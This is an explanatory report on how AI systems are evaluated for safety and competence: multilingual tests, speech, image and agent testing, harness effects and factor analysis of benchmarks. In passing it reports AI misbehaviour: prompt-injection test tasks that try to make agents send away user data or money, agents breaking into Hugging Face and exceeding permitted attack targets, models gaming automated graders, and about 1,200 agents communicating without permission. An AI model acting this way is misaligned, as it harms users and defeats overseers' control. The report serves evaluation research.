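De la Fuente and colleagues found that translating the voting questions into Spanish lowered the share of accurate and complete responses from 71% to 55%. GPT-5.5's share fell by only 7 percentage points, while Muse Spark's fell by 23, from 61% to 38%. More of the Spanish answers were basically correct but lacked the details needed to act on them, and the share of outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%. The models could search the web in both languages, so the gap probably doesn't come only from what they had memorized.

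Gardner reports that in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the chatbots refused to answer, returned an error or gave no response for 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English. Spanish is one of the world's most widely written languages, so there is little reason to expect smaller gaps in languages with less text for models to learn from.

De la Fuente and colleagues also tested the models' conduct by asking leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as rumors about voting machines. The models refuted these claims at similar rates in Spanish and English. A language model coded the responses, and people checked only 5% of them, or about 30 out of 600. Still, the finding suggests that a reviewer might need to repeat the factual tests in Spanish more urgently than the misinformation tests.

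A broader test of conduct had less reassuring results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Native speakers judged whether each response was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

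One model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. This pattern across languages is more useful than the averages, because both models are now old and Vij and colleagues treat the scores as only indicative, since they used a single run per language and had few human judges.

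The models were weakest overall at resisting attempts to defeat their safeguards, particularly outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in other languages, and the gap between English and the best language was about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. A team that tested all ten languages in only one of these areas would have reached opposite conclusions about English depending on which area it chose. HELM's approach of covering tasks and languages separately assumes that such differences are small, and in this test they were not.

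Scores also depended on the model. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm, so a reviewer could not have used either model's Swahili results to predict the other's.

Every language needed human judges. Vij and colleagues also had a third model grade the responses, and in six of the ten languages its grades differed from the human judges' more than 5% of the time, reaching 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Often the response opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the automated grader passed it. In one case, a user asked about using a lock of hair they had from a named person for a DNA test. The model explained what the test requires and advised consulting a professional. The grader passed this response as factual, but the human judge thought it encouraged an invasion of privacy.

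Running the full set of 699 prompts on two models produces 1,398 responses per language. At five minutes each, judging them takes one person about 117 hours. Thirty languages would take about 3,500 hours, or a little over two years of one person's work. A developer could manage that for five types of harm, but the work would require fluent speakers of all 30 languages, and each person could help with only a few of them.

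### What a translated test misses

Translating an existing test saves a good deal of work. The institutes reused English and Japanese prompts, the same five categories and the same standards for an acceptable response, so they didn't have to design a new test for Telugu. They newly translated more than 6,000 prompts, using both people and software, and native speakers checked the results. Software alone would have been a poor choice for some languages. The Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly slipped into Mandarin and needed heavy editing.

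A correct translation can also make a bad test. One prompt was about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The translators had written the Cantonese version for readers in Hong Kong, but the Canadian team judged the responses by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016, so a request that was meant to be harmful had become legal. Cantonese was therefore more than one test condition, because the right answer depended on where the speaker lived.

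Vij and colleagues report that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a flat "no" would seem impolite. A grader that looks for an explicit refusal could therefore miss a safe answer. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, but this makes languages harder to compare because the tests are no longer quite the same. A team needs matching questions to find out whether a model does worse in Swahili than in English, and questions that Kenyans would ask to find out whether it is safe for people in Kenya.

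Some harmful requests may have no English original to translate. An insult about caste or a rumor about a local ethnic group might never occur to someone writing a test in California. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, describes this as the difficulty of reconciling global harms with local contexts. A partial solution is to combine professional translations of English prompts with prompts written by hand for a particular culture, as in RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts for provoking offensive text in many languages. Someone has to write the second kind anew for each culture, so that part of the work does grow with the number of languages.

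Published tests leave out many combinations of subject and language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 144 safety datasets, 113 of which were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, found that English dominates work on benchmarks, training methods and attacks, while languages with little digital text get very little attention. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, add that few developers report safety work in languages other than English, and that averages across languages can hide the language with the worst results.

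A long list of tested languages can be misleading, because the tests in some of them may be poor or incomplete. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) found that the Hausa portion of one collection fell below the translation quality its creators required. Swahili prompts made by the same process passed comfortably, so the problem was not inherent in working with African languages. They also found no material on self-harm or sexual content that was originally written in the African languages they studied. Literal translation may be least useful on these subjects, because people often speak about them indirectly. OpenAI's network of clinicians has experience in 60 countries, which should help in writing such tests, but someone would still have to write and check them in each language.

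### What carries over from English

Developers would avoid much of this work if training a model to behave well in English reliably improved its behavior in every language. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found a clear case of this in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained several language models on 24,576 pairs of English texts, each pair containing a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt. The training method, *direct preference optimization*, makes the harmless continuation more likely relative to the toxic one.

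They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages, generated 25 continuations of each, and measured how often at least one was toxic. Averaged across the languages, the figure fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for a small multilingual model called mGPT, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for the larger Llama 3. Li and colleagues think the effect was smaller in the larger models because they adjusted less than 2% of those models' parameters.

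They also looked inside the models for the reason. Some units in a language model respond to toxic prompts and make toxic words more likely, and they do both in several languages. Training in English made these units less active, so the improvement appeared in the other languages too. A mechanism like this is better evidence for transfer than a series of good scores, because it gives reviewers some basis for expecting the same result in a language they have not tested.

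The transfer was uneven, though. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues could partly predict such differences with *bilingual sentence retrieval*, which tests whether a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly. The better a language matched English on this test, the more the English training helped. The test needs only pairs of translated sentences, so a review team could use it to rank 30 languages and have native speakers start with those that match English poorly. The team would have to confirm that the ranking also works for other kinds of conduct and for larger models.

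Li and colleagues could study only languages that their automated toxicity scorer supported. This excludes the languages where transfer would save the most work, and where there are fewer ways to check that it has happened. The continuations were only 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the result may not apply to a long conversation in which someone gradually works up to a harmful request.

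Refusing harmful requests seems to transfer less well. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found only limited carryover from English, even to a language as well supported as Chinese. They suggest that transfer may depend on the task, since other researchers found that English training carried over to other languages for writing summaries but made models worse at answering questions in them. The weak results in the joint test are consistent with limited transfer. Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) also reports that safety training can become less effective outside English, especially in languages with little training data.

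This limits how much transfer can save. In the last example of the previous section, a 31st language took 300 hours to review, with about 250 spent on its one dangerous cell and fewer than 50 on the other 19 cells combined. Strong evidence of transfer might let a team skip most of the ordinary cells, but that would save fewer than 50 hours. To save the rest, reviewers would have to rely on English results for the requests that could do the most harm, where the evidence for transfer is weakest.

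## What do images, speech, tools and long tasks add to review?

A new tool or medium can make each test much more work to set up and its result much more work to read. The earlier count of pairs leaves out this work, and by that count a new tool adds no tests. Speech can carry a hazard that reviewers know from text, such as instructions for a crime, but it also makes new hazards possible, such as imitating someone's voice. A picture and a sentence that are each harmless can be dangerous together, and testing them separately won't reveal this.

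### Speech

OpenAI had to deal with both known and new hazards in 2024, when it released GPT-4o, a model that could listen and talk as well as read and write. For the known hazards, it reused the prompts and grading rules from its existing tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that staff turned the written prompts into speech with a voice generator, fed the recordings to the model and scored a transcript of the spoken answer.

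The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech, and avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech. OpenAI concluded that its training against harmful text had carried over to audio. The results are fairly good evidence for this, since the prompts were the same in both media. But unsafe answers rose from about 5% in text to about 7% in speech. If that difference is real, a reviewer could not assume that the failure rate in speech is exactly as low as in text.

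Generated speech is also clearer than most people's speech. OpenAI varied the voices, using 27 English samples from speakers in many countries, and found that the model's safety behavior stayed the same. But the converted tests did not cover background noise, tone of voice or people talking over each other, and OpenAI had anecdotal evidence that the model's safeguards weakened with poor recordings, noise, echoes or interruptions. The converted tests may therefore have shown strong transfer partly because they left out much of what makes speech different from text.

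A transcript also cannot show a fault in the sound itself. In rare cases GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice when it answered, though its words might have been ordinary. OpenAI had to build a separate detector that compares the model's voice with the approved one and ends the conversation if they differ. In the company's own tests, the detector caught every meaningful deviation but also raised some false alarms.

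Identifying speakers needed another new test, which included both requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. The model should refuse to name a celebrity from the sound of their voice, but if someone recites "four score and seven years ago," it should recognize Abraham Lincoln's words. Further training raised the share of correct refusals from 83% to 98%, and the share of correct answers to permitted questions from 70% to 83%. OpenAI also tested whether the model would guess at things a voice does not reveal, such as the speaker's intelligence or religion.

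To find such hazards, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to provoke bad behavior in four phases, the last in the iPhone app. OpenAI also surveyed more than 3,800 people to learn whether a talking model is unusually persuasive. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as human ones. OpenAI rated the risk from persuasion as low for voice and medium for text, so applying the text rating to voice would have overstated the risk.

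For much of this work, as for the mental health work in the previous section, a developer can reuse the definitions and detectors for later models. But a strong result for refusals does not show how well other abilities carry over. OpenAI ran 22 text-only evaluations of GPT-4o's medical knowledge and noted that someone still had to test whether the results held in speech.

### Pictures, alone and with words

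More recent evidence suggests that safeguards work less well when a model produces pictures. The benchmark *UniSAFE* (2026) has seven kinds of task, four that produce an image and three that produce text. Attempts to get harmful output from GPT-5 succeeded on average 8.1% of the time for text and 33% for images. Most of the other models also did worse with images, though GPT-5 was one of the two most extreme cases. *UniSAFE* links the gap to researchers having paid more attention to making text safe. Part of the gap may also come from the tasks themselves, since editing a photograph has no exact equivalent in text.

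This may be consistent with OpenAI's result for speech. A spoken answer consists mainly of words, so training on which words to avoid should help, whereas a harmful picture may contain no words.

Results are more encouraging for pictures that people give to a model. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), researchers trained only the language part of models that accept both images and text to stop giving harmful answers. This greatly reduced harmful answers to attacks that used media other than text. Including pictures in the training data helped little, and the range of harms in the data mattered much more. If current models work the same way, reviewers who have thoroughly tested a hazard in text may need only a modest sample of picture tests to confirm that the safeguard still works.

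That reasoning applies less well when neither the picture nor the text contains anything harmful. Suppose someone photographs a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia cleaner and asks, "Can I use these together on my bathroom floor?" The right answer is no, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. But the photograph only shows cleaning products, and the same question would be harmless with a picture of a mop and a bucket, so a safeguard that looks for harmful pictures or sentences has nothing to detect.

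*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark for such cases. Its instructions for preparing a test question include removing from the text anything the picture already shows. In the bleach example, the question could not contain the word "bleach", because a model might then notice the danger without looking at the photograph. People also had to check that the picture and question together could lead a model into an unsafe answer and that no step in the reasoning was missing. According to *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the benchmark's subjects include self-harm, illegal activities, privacy and discrimination.

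Another benchmark, HoliSafe, covers five combinations of picture and text. Each can be safe or unsafe, which gives four combinations, and the pairs in which both are safe are split by whether they are harmful together. Comparing results across these groups helps a reviewer find the cause of a failure. A model that does well when either part is harmful, but badly when two safe parts are harmful together, probably recognizes dangerous content but doesn't work out what the parts mean in combination.

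Such failures depend on what the picture and the sentence mean together, unlike the ones that Wan and Wang produced by blurring pictures and garbling questions. A computer can generate every combination of blur and typing errors. But a team with 1,000 safe pictures and 1,000 safe sentences could make a million pairs, nearly all of them nonsensical or harmless. A covering array that pairs "image" with "household advice" could include hundreds of photographs of mops and still miss the dangerous pair, so somebody who knows that bleach and ammonia are dangerous to mix has to think of that example.

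A model could do some of the sorting. *SafeGRPO* (2025) prompts a model to score the safety of the picture, the text and the combination separately, each from 0 to 10, and to give its confidence in each score. A pair whose picture and text score high separately but low together is a good candidate for human review. But this works only if the grader detects the danger. If it also misses the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia, it will pass both the question and the bad answer.

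### Tools

If a chatbot picks the wrong Alex from a list of contacts, the user may notice before acting on the answer. An *agent*, a model that can carry out a series of steps with tools, may already have emailed a file to the wrong Alex. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but with tools the mistake can do damage without a person acting on it.

The right action can also depend on facts that are not in the user's request. Suppose a user asks an agent to post the tweets saved in a file. The agent should post them, but if one contains a password, it should leave that tweet out or ask first. A reviewer therefore has to write the request, the file, and every inbox, calendar and web page that the agent might open.

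One way to avoid building all this by hand is to have a second language model simulate the tools and invent plausible results, as the benchmark ToolEmu, first published in 2023, did. This method is flexible, but the same command may produce a different result each time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) borrowed 25 of ToolEmu's tasks for *International Joint Testing Exercise*, but wrote the tools by hand so that they could compare agents fairly across languages.

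Their exercise followed up the ten-language test in the previous section, and largely the same public bodies ran it. The institutes published results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested two models as agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools per language. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Most came from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya's institute wrote ten more. Some were originally questions for chatbots, so the testers changed requests such as "how can I do this" to "do this for me" and added the necessary tools.

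Some requests were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or message in which someone had hidden an instruction to send away the user's data or money. To pass, the agent had to ignore the instruction without abandoning the user's task. The remaining requests were vague or risky, such as sending information to one of several people with the same name. The agent could pass by asking which person the user meant.

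One model passed an average of 46% of its tasks across languages, and the other passed 23%. The best result for any language was 57%. In the earlier test of conversations, the averages were 85.1% and 73.7%. The two tests used different models and subjects, so Seah and colleagues treat the lower scores only as a sign that safety is harder for agents.

Not every failure behind these low pass rates involved harm. Agents also failed if they refused a harmless task or could not complete one of the vague tasks for technical reasons. In English, about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The pass rate therefore depends on both competence and conduct. If an agent tries to commit fraud but does not know how to use the tools, a more capable successor with the same conduct could succeed. Seah and colleagues warn that the frequent technical failures made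 it hard to tell how safely the agents would behave as they became more capable.

Automated graders were also less reliable than in the conversation test. One disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Sometimes an agent began carrying out a malicious request, then stopped to ask for clarification. The human judges failed it for the part it had done, while some graders passed it because it had not finished. In another case, the graders classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

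People therefore had to read the runs themselves. Testing two agents on 156 tasks each produces 312 runs per language. At 15 minutes per run, reading them would take 78 hours for one language, or about 700 hours for nine. This estimate covers only one run of each task, two types of harm and fairly simple tools.

Preparing the tests took work too. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and inconsistent names could break a test. If the translator changed a person's name in the request but not in the simulated contact list, the agent would fail to find the person, and the test would not measure its conduct. Some tools were also unrealistic. An imitation of the search function on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, did not accept GitHub's usual search commands, so agents that knew the real site used it wrongly. A few times, agents remarked that they seemed to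 be in a simulation, so they might act differently with real accounts.

Newer tests show large improvements in some kinds of conduct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes results from GDPx, a benchmark whose tasks include healthcare and insurance work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the benchmark's alignment measure, compared with 9.3% for the previous best model. Much of the gain came from asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data. Mowshowitz is unimpressed by the measure and still considers the model "pretty misaligned," partly because it tends to pursue what an automated grader will reward instead of what the user wanted. Both judgments could be right, because an agent that handles a patient's records carefully may still neglect the purpose of a programming task, and one score for agent conduct cannot cover both.

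Some tests exist only because of an earlier failure. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. By the rule of three, however, no failures in 100 trials would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

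### The software around the model

An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Two products can use the same model with different harnesses. If the harness strongly affects what the model does, a reviewer cannot assume that a result for one product holds for the other.

OpenAI's models did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

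OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarized a long history instead of cutting off the beginning, which is called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a harness that raised its model's score, but it uses the same two settings in its own products, so the higher score is probably a better guide to what its customers get.

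ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra in both kinds of harness. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and summarizing long histories. The table gives the scores at each reasoning-effort setting, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

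| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting makes a difference of 45 percentage points in the standard harness and almost none in the adapted one. A reviewer who had studied only the standard harness might have concluded that low effort makes this model bad at unfamiliar games, which isn't true in the adapted harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but again only with a special setup.

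ARC Prize now publishes scores from both a shared harness and an adapted one. The shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The adapted score is often more important for a safety review. A developer who tests for a dangerous ability in a bare harness may conclude that the model lacks it, and a customer may then use better software to elicit it. Although a high score proves that an ability exists, a low score in one harness is weak evidence that it is absent.

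The harness can also change how many tools there are to review. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. A list of the agent's tools made beforehand would have had only one entry, the ability to run code.

Some changes to a harness matter less. In a separate part of the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues tested two models on computer security problems and found that neither rewording the instructions nor removing a tool significantly changed how often the models succeeded. This result calls for caution because the two main tools, one for running system commands and one for running Python programs, could do much of the same work, so an agent that lost one could use the other. The models also solved few of the harder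 problems even before the changes, so their success rate on those could not have fallen much.

These results suggest that a reviewer should look at what a change to the harness does before deciding how much to retest. Removing one of two overlapping tools may need only a brief check. Letting an agent remember its earlier reasoning, or giving it access to something it couldn't reach before, could change its competence enough to make old results useless. The evidence here is mostly about competence, but conduct may also change with the harness, since safeguards are often part of it. Anthropic objected to tests of Claude's election answers through a developer interface for this reason.

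### Long tasks and many agents

The earlier count treated each tool as on or off, but an agent also chooses which tool to use at each step. With ten tools, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and 100 billion billion sequences of 20 steps, without counting what the agent types into each tool. Most are pointless, and many of the rest are equivalent, so reviewers don't need to test them all. But they can't list the important ones in advance, so in practice they have to run the agent and see what it does.

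Longer tasks also have more steps at which an agent can fail, so a small failure rate per step matters more. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance that it completes 500 steps without a serious mistake is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so about 39% of such tasks would contain at least one. To keep the chance of a serious mistake in the whole task below 1 in 1,000, the rate per step would have to be about 1 in 500,000. Real steps are not independent, because an agent may notice and repair an error or build the rest of its work on it. Reviewers therefore cannot predict how an agent will do on a long task simply by multiplying out its results on short ones.

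Long tasks can run on many machines at once, but reading the records is harder to speed up. In simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task. Running 3,000 such tasks, enough to indicate a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if none failed, would take 2,000 hours, or less than a day on 100 machines. If a person needs an hour to read each record, reviewing them all would take 3,000 hours, almost two years of one person's work. Reviewing the same number of answers at five minutes each would take 250 hours.

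Checking only the final result would save most of this time, but it can miss both incompetence and bad conduct. In a 2024 test of whether GPT-4o could act independently, a few runs satisfied the automated grader without completing the task. OpenAI read the record of one and found that the model had started a web server of the right form but had not connected it to the language model it was supposed to run. An agent could also open a private file while producing a correct spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet would not reveal this. Seah and colleagues therefore consider an agent's steps as important to assess as its outcome.

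Results also vary between runs of the same task. In the computer security tests, two models tried each problem ten times. On the easier set of 79 problems, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model was similarly inconsistent on 39. Seah and colleagues found that five attempts gave nearly as steady an estimate of the average success rate as ten. Reviewers can therefore measure ordinary competence with a manageable number of runs, but so few runs will rarely reveal failures that occur once in thousands.

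They also found that doubling the agents' token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved their success, with most of the benefit coming before 1 million. One model usually reached its limit on the harder problems it failed, but raising the limit did not help. Testers could therefore have stopped many of those runs early with little loss. This may not hold for newer agents in harnesses that help them remember what they have learned, because such agents can gain much more from long runs in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

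When many agents work at once, reviewers may have to read their records together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated without permission, which tests of single agents could have missed. The three investigators had about 1,300 very long records to examine and six days on OpenAI's premises. Even at an hour each, reading all the records would have taken one person more than nine months. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

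## Can tests of a few abilities predict performance on many tasks?

Reviewers could skip much of this grading and reading if they could use a few inexpensive tests to predict how well a model would do in cells that nobody has checked. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects seem unrelated, so a small number of shared abilities may explain most results. If so, a reviewer could measure those abilities in a model and predict its other results. This would help mainly with judging competence, since a capable model does not necessarily behave well.

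### How researchers look for shared abilities

The usual method is *factor analysis*, which psychologists have long applied to human test scores. The researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then calculates the *correlation* between each pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if the scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if a high score on one test doesn't make a high or low score on the other more likely.

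Suppose that all the tests depend partly on one ability, g. A model's score on test i is then

scoreᵢ = λᵢ × g + remainderᵢ

The scores and g have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 1. The number λᵢ, the test's *loading*, measures how strongly the test depends on the ability. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 produce a correlation of 0.72. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the ability accounts for, so even a loading of 0.9 leaves 19% unexplained. With several abilities, the equation has one term for each, and researchers have to guess what each ability is from the tests with high loadings on it.

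In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to HELM's results for 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modeling, so a change that improves one ability may harm another.

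The sample was small and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly, although a second statistical method gave similar results. Oddly, a test of social bias loaded very highly on the reasoning factor, as did a test of school arithmetic, so a test meant to measure how a model behaves may largely measure how capable it is.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covered far more models and found a single dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, and this general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. In people, the corresponding figures are usually 0.45 to 0.50 and 40 to 50%. Ilić and Gignac caution that their tests were less varied than a full intelligence test and did not cover spatial ability, which may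 have made the general factor look stronger.

Ilić and Gignac's correlations also show that the subjects of two tests can be a poor guide to whether results on one predict results on the other. Questions about law, ethics and philosophy correlated 0.98 with questions about health, while two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test correlated only 0.35. Chance affects short tests more, and these sets had only 51 and 41 questions, but correcting for this with the reliability figures they report raises the correlation only to about 0.44. A reviewer who treats elementary mathematics as one cell could therefore test one set and badly misjudge performance on the other.

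### Predicting a harder test from easier ones

It matters more to reviewers whether shared abilities can predict a model's score on a test it has not taken. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models on eight common benchmarks and applied *principal component analysis*, a related method that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first of these sums, or components, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%.

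They then described each model by its values on the main components, S₁, S₂ and so on. With three components, their formula for a model's error rate on a harder test is

logit(error rate) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The *logit* maps the range from 0 to 1 onto an unlimited range, so predicted error rates level off as they approach 0% or 100%. The values of β and α come from models that have already taken the harder test. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on agent benchmarks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and found that programming ability mattered most.

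This is encouraging because agents take so much work to test. But someone must first give the harder test to a range of models, and Ruan and colleagues recommend 10 to 20. To predict the quality of medical advice in Swahili, a team might have doctors judge 30 answers from each of ten models. At five minutes per answer, that takes 25 hours, compared with two and a half hours to judge 30 answers from just the model the team cares about. The prediction saves work only if the team reuses the formula for many later models.

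### Does one ability lie behind the scores?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them. An S-shaped curve for each benchmark converts a model's index value into an expected score on that benchmark.

Epoch AI comb benchmarks into a single index because even dissimilar benchmarks rank models in much the same order. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, though one was as low as 0.46. The index includes these benchmarks, which makes their correlations with it somewhat higher than a new test's would be.

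In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined how models' benchmark scores differ after removing general ability. The first component, general ability, captured about half the variation in scores. The second, which was only borderline significant, was higher for models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence "Claudiness", and OpenAI's scored lowest.

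The analysis offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on each. Both worlds would produce almost the same correlations. A reviewer would be much safer assuming that performance on tested tasks carries over to others in the deep world, because an underlying ability should also help with tasks that no developer thought to train for.

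Epoch AI sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, but training on that data could also improve performance on other tasks.

More data of the same kind may not settle this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, but it attributes this partly to many benchmarks measuring the same thing. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), factor analysis and formulas like the one above wrongly treat a model's scale as an ability. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, just as older children tend to be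 better at both spelling and running, but a spelling test would not necessarily show which child in a class of ten-year-olds runs fastest.

### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which doesn't require testing many models on each new task. It rates the demands of each question and compares them with the model's abilities.

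They began by writing 18 rating scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. One of the other two measures how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorized a common one. The last measures how much work a question contains, because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one but don't demand more mathematical ability. Each scale starts at 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, and has an open top level of 5 or more.

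One question might describe Sally leaving a marble in a basket and Anne moving it to a box while Sally is away, then ask where Sally will look for it. This question may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 existing tasks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They checked that the model's ratings agreed well with people's. *Scales++* (2025) uses such ratings to choose questions for shortened benchmarks.

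Researchers then run a model on the rated questions and plot its success against the level of demand on each scale. These curves give 18 ability levels, which make up the model's profile. Unlike the results of factor analysis, the profile does not depend on which other models they included.

A reviewer predicts the result on a new question by having a language model rate the question's demands, then comparing them with the profile of the model under review. In Zhou and colleagues' simplified example, a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2. For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a small program to estimate the chance of success from all the ratings and how hard the answer is to guess.

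Zhou and colleagues tested this method on 15 models. It predicted success on individual questions better than two alternatives that learned directly from the text of the questions. Its advantage was greatest for tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data, which is the situation a reviewer faces in an unchecked cell. Before replacing testing with this method, a reviewer would also need to know how often it predicts success on questions that the model then gets wrong, and whether those questions are the dangerous ones.

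This could save a lot of work because nobody has to judge the model's answers to the new questions. Once the profile exists, a team could rate thousands of medical questions automatically and send doctors only those on which the model seems likely to do poorly.

But a profile can predict only failures that its scales capture, and none of the 18 scales covers the language a question is asked in. Translating voting questions into Spanish hardly changes the reasoning or knowledge they require, yet de la Fuente and colleagues got fewer accurate and complete answers in Spanish than in English. The scale for unusual questions might reflect some of this difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales, including some for tendencies that affect safety or fairness. Someone would then have to test whether the new scales predict behavior as well as the old ones predict correct answers.

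### How much a high correlation leaves unexplained

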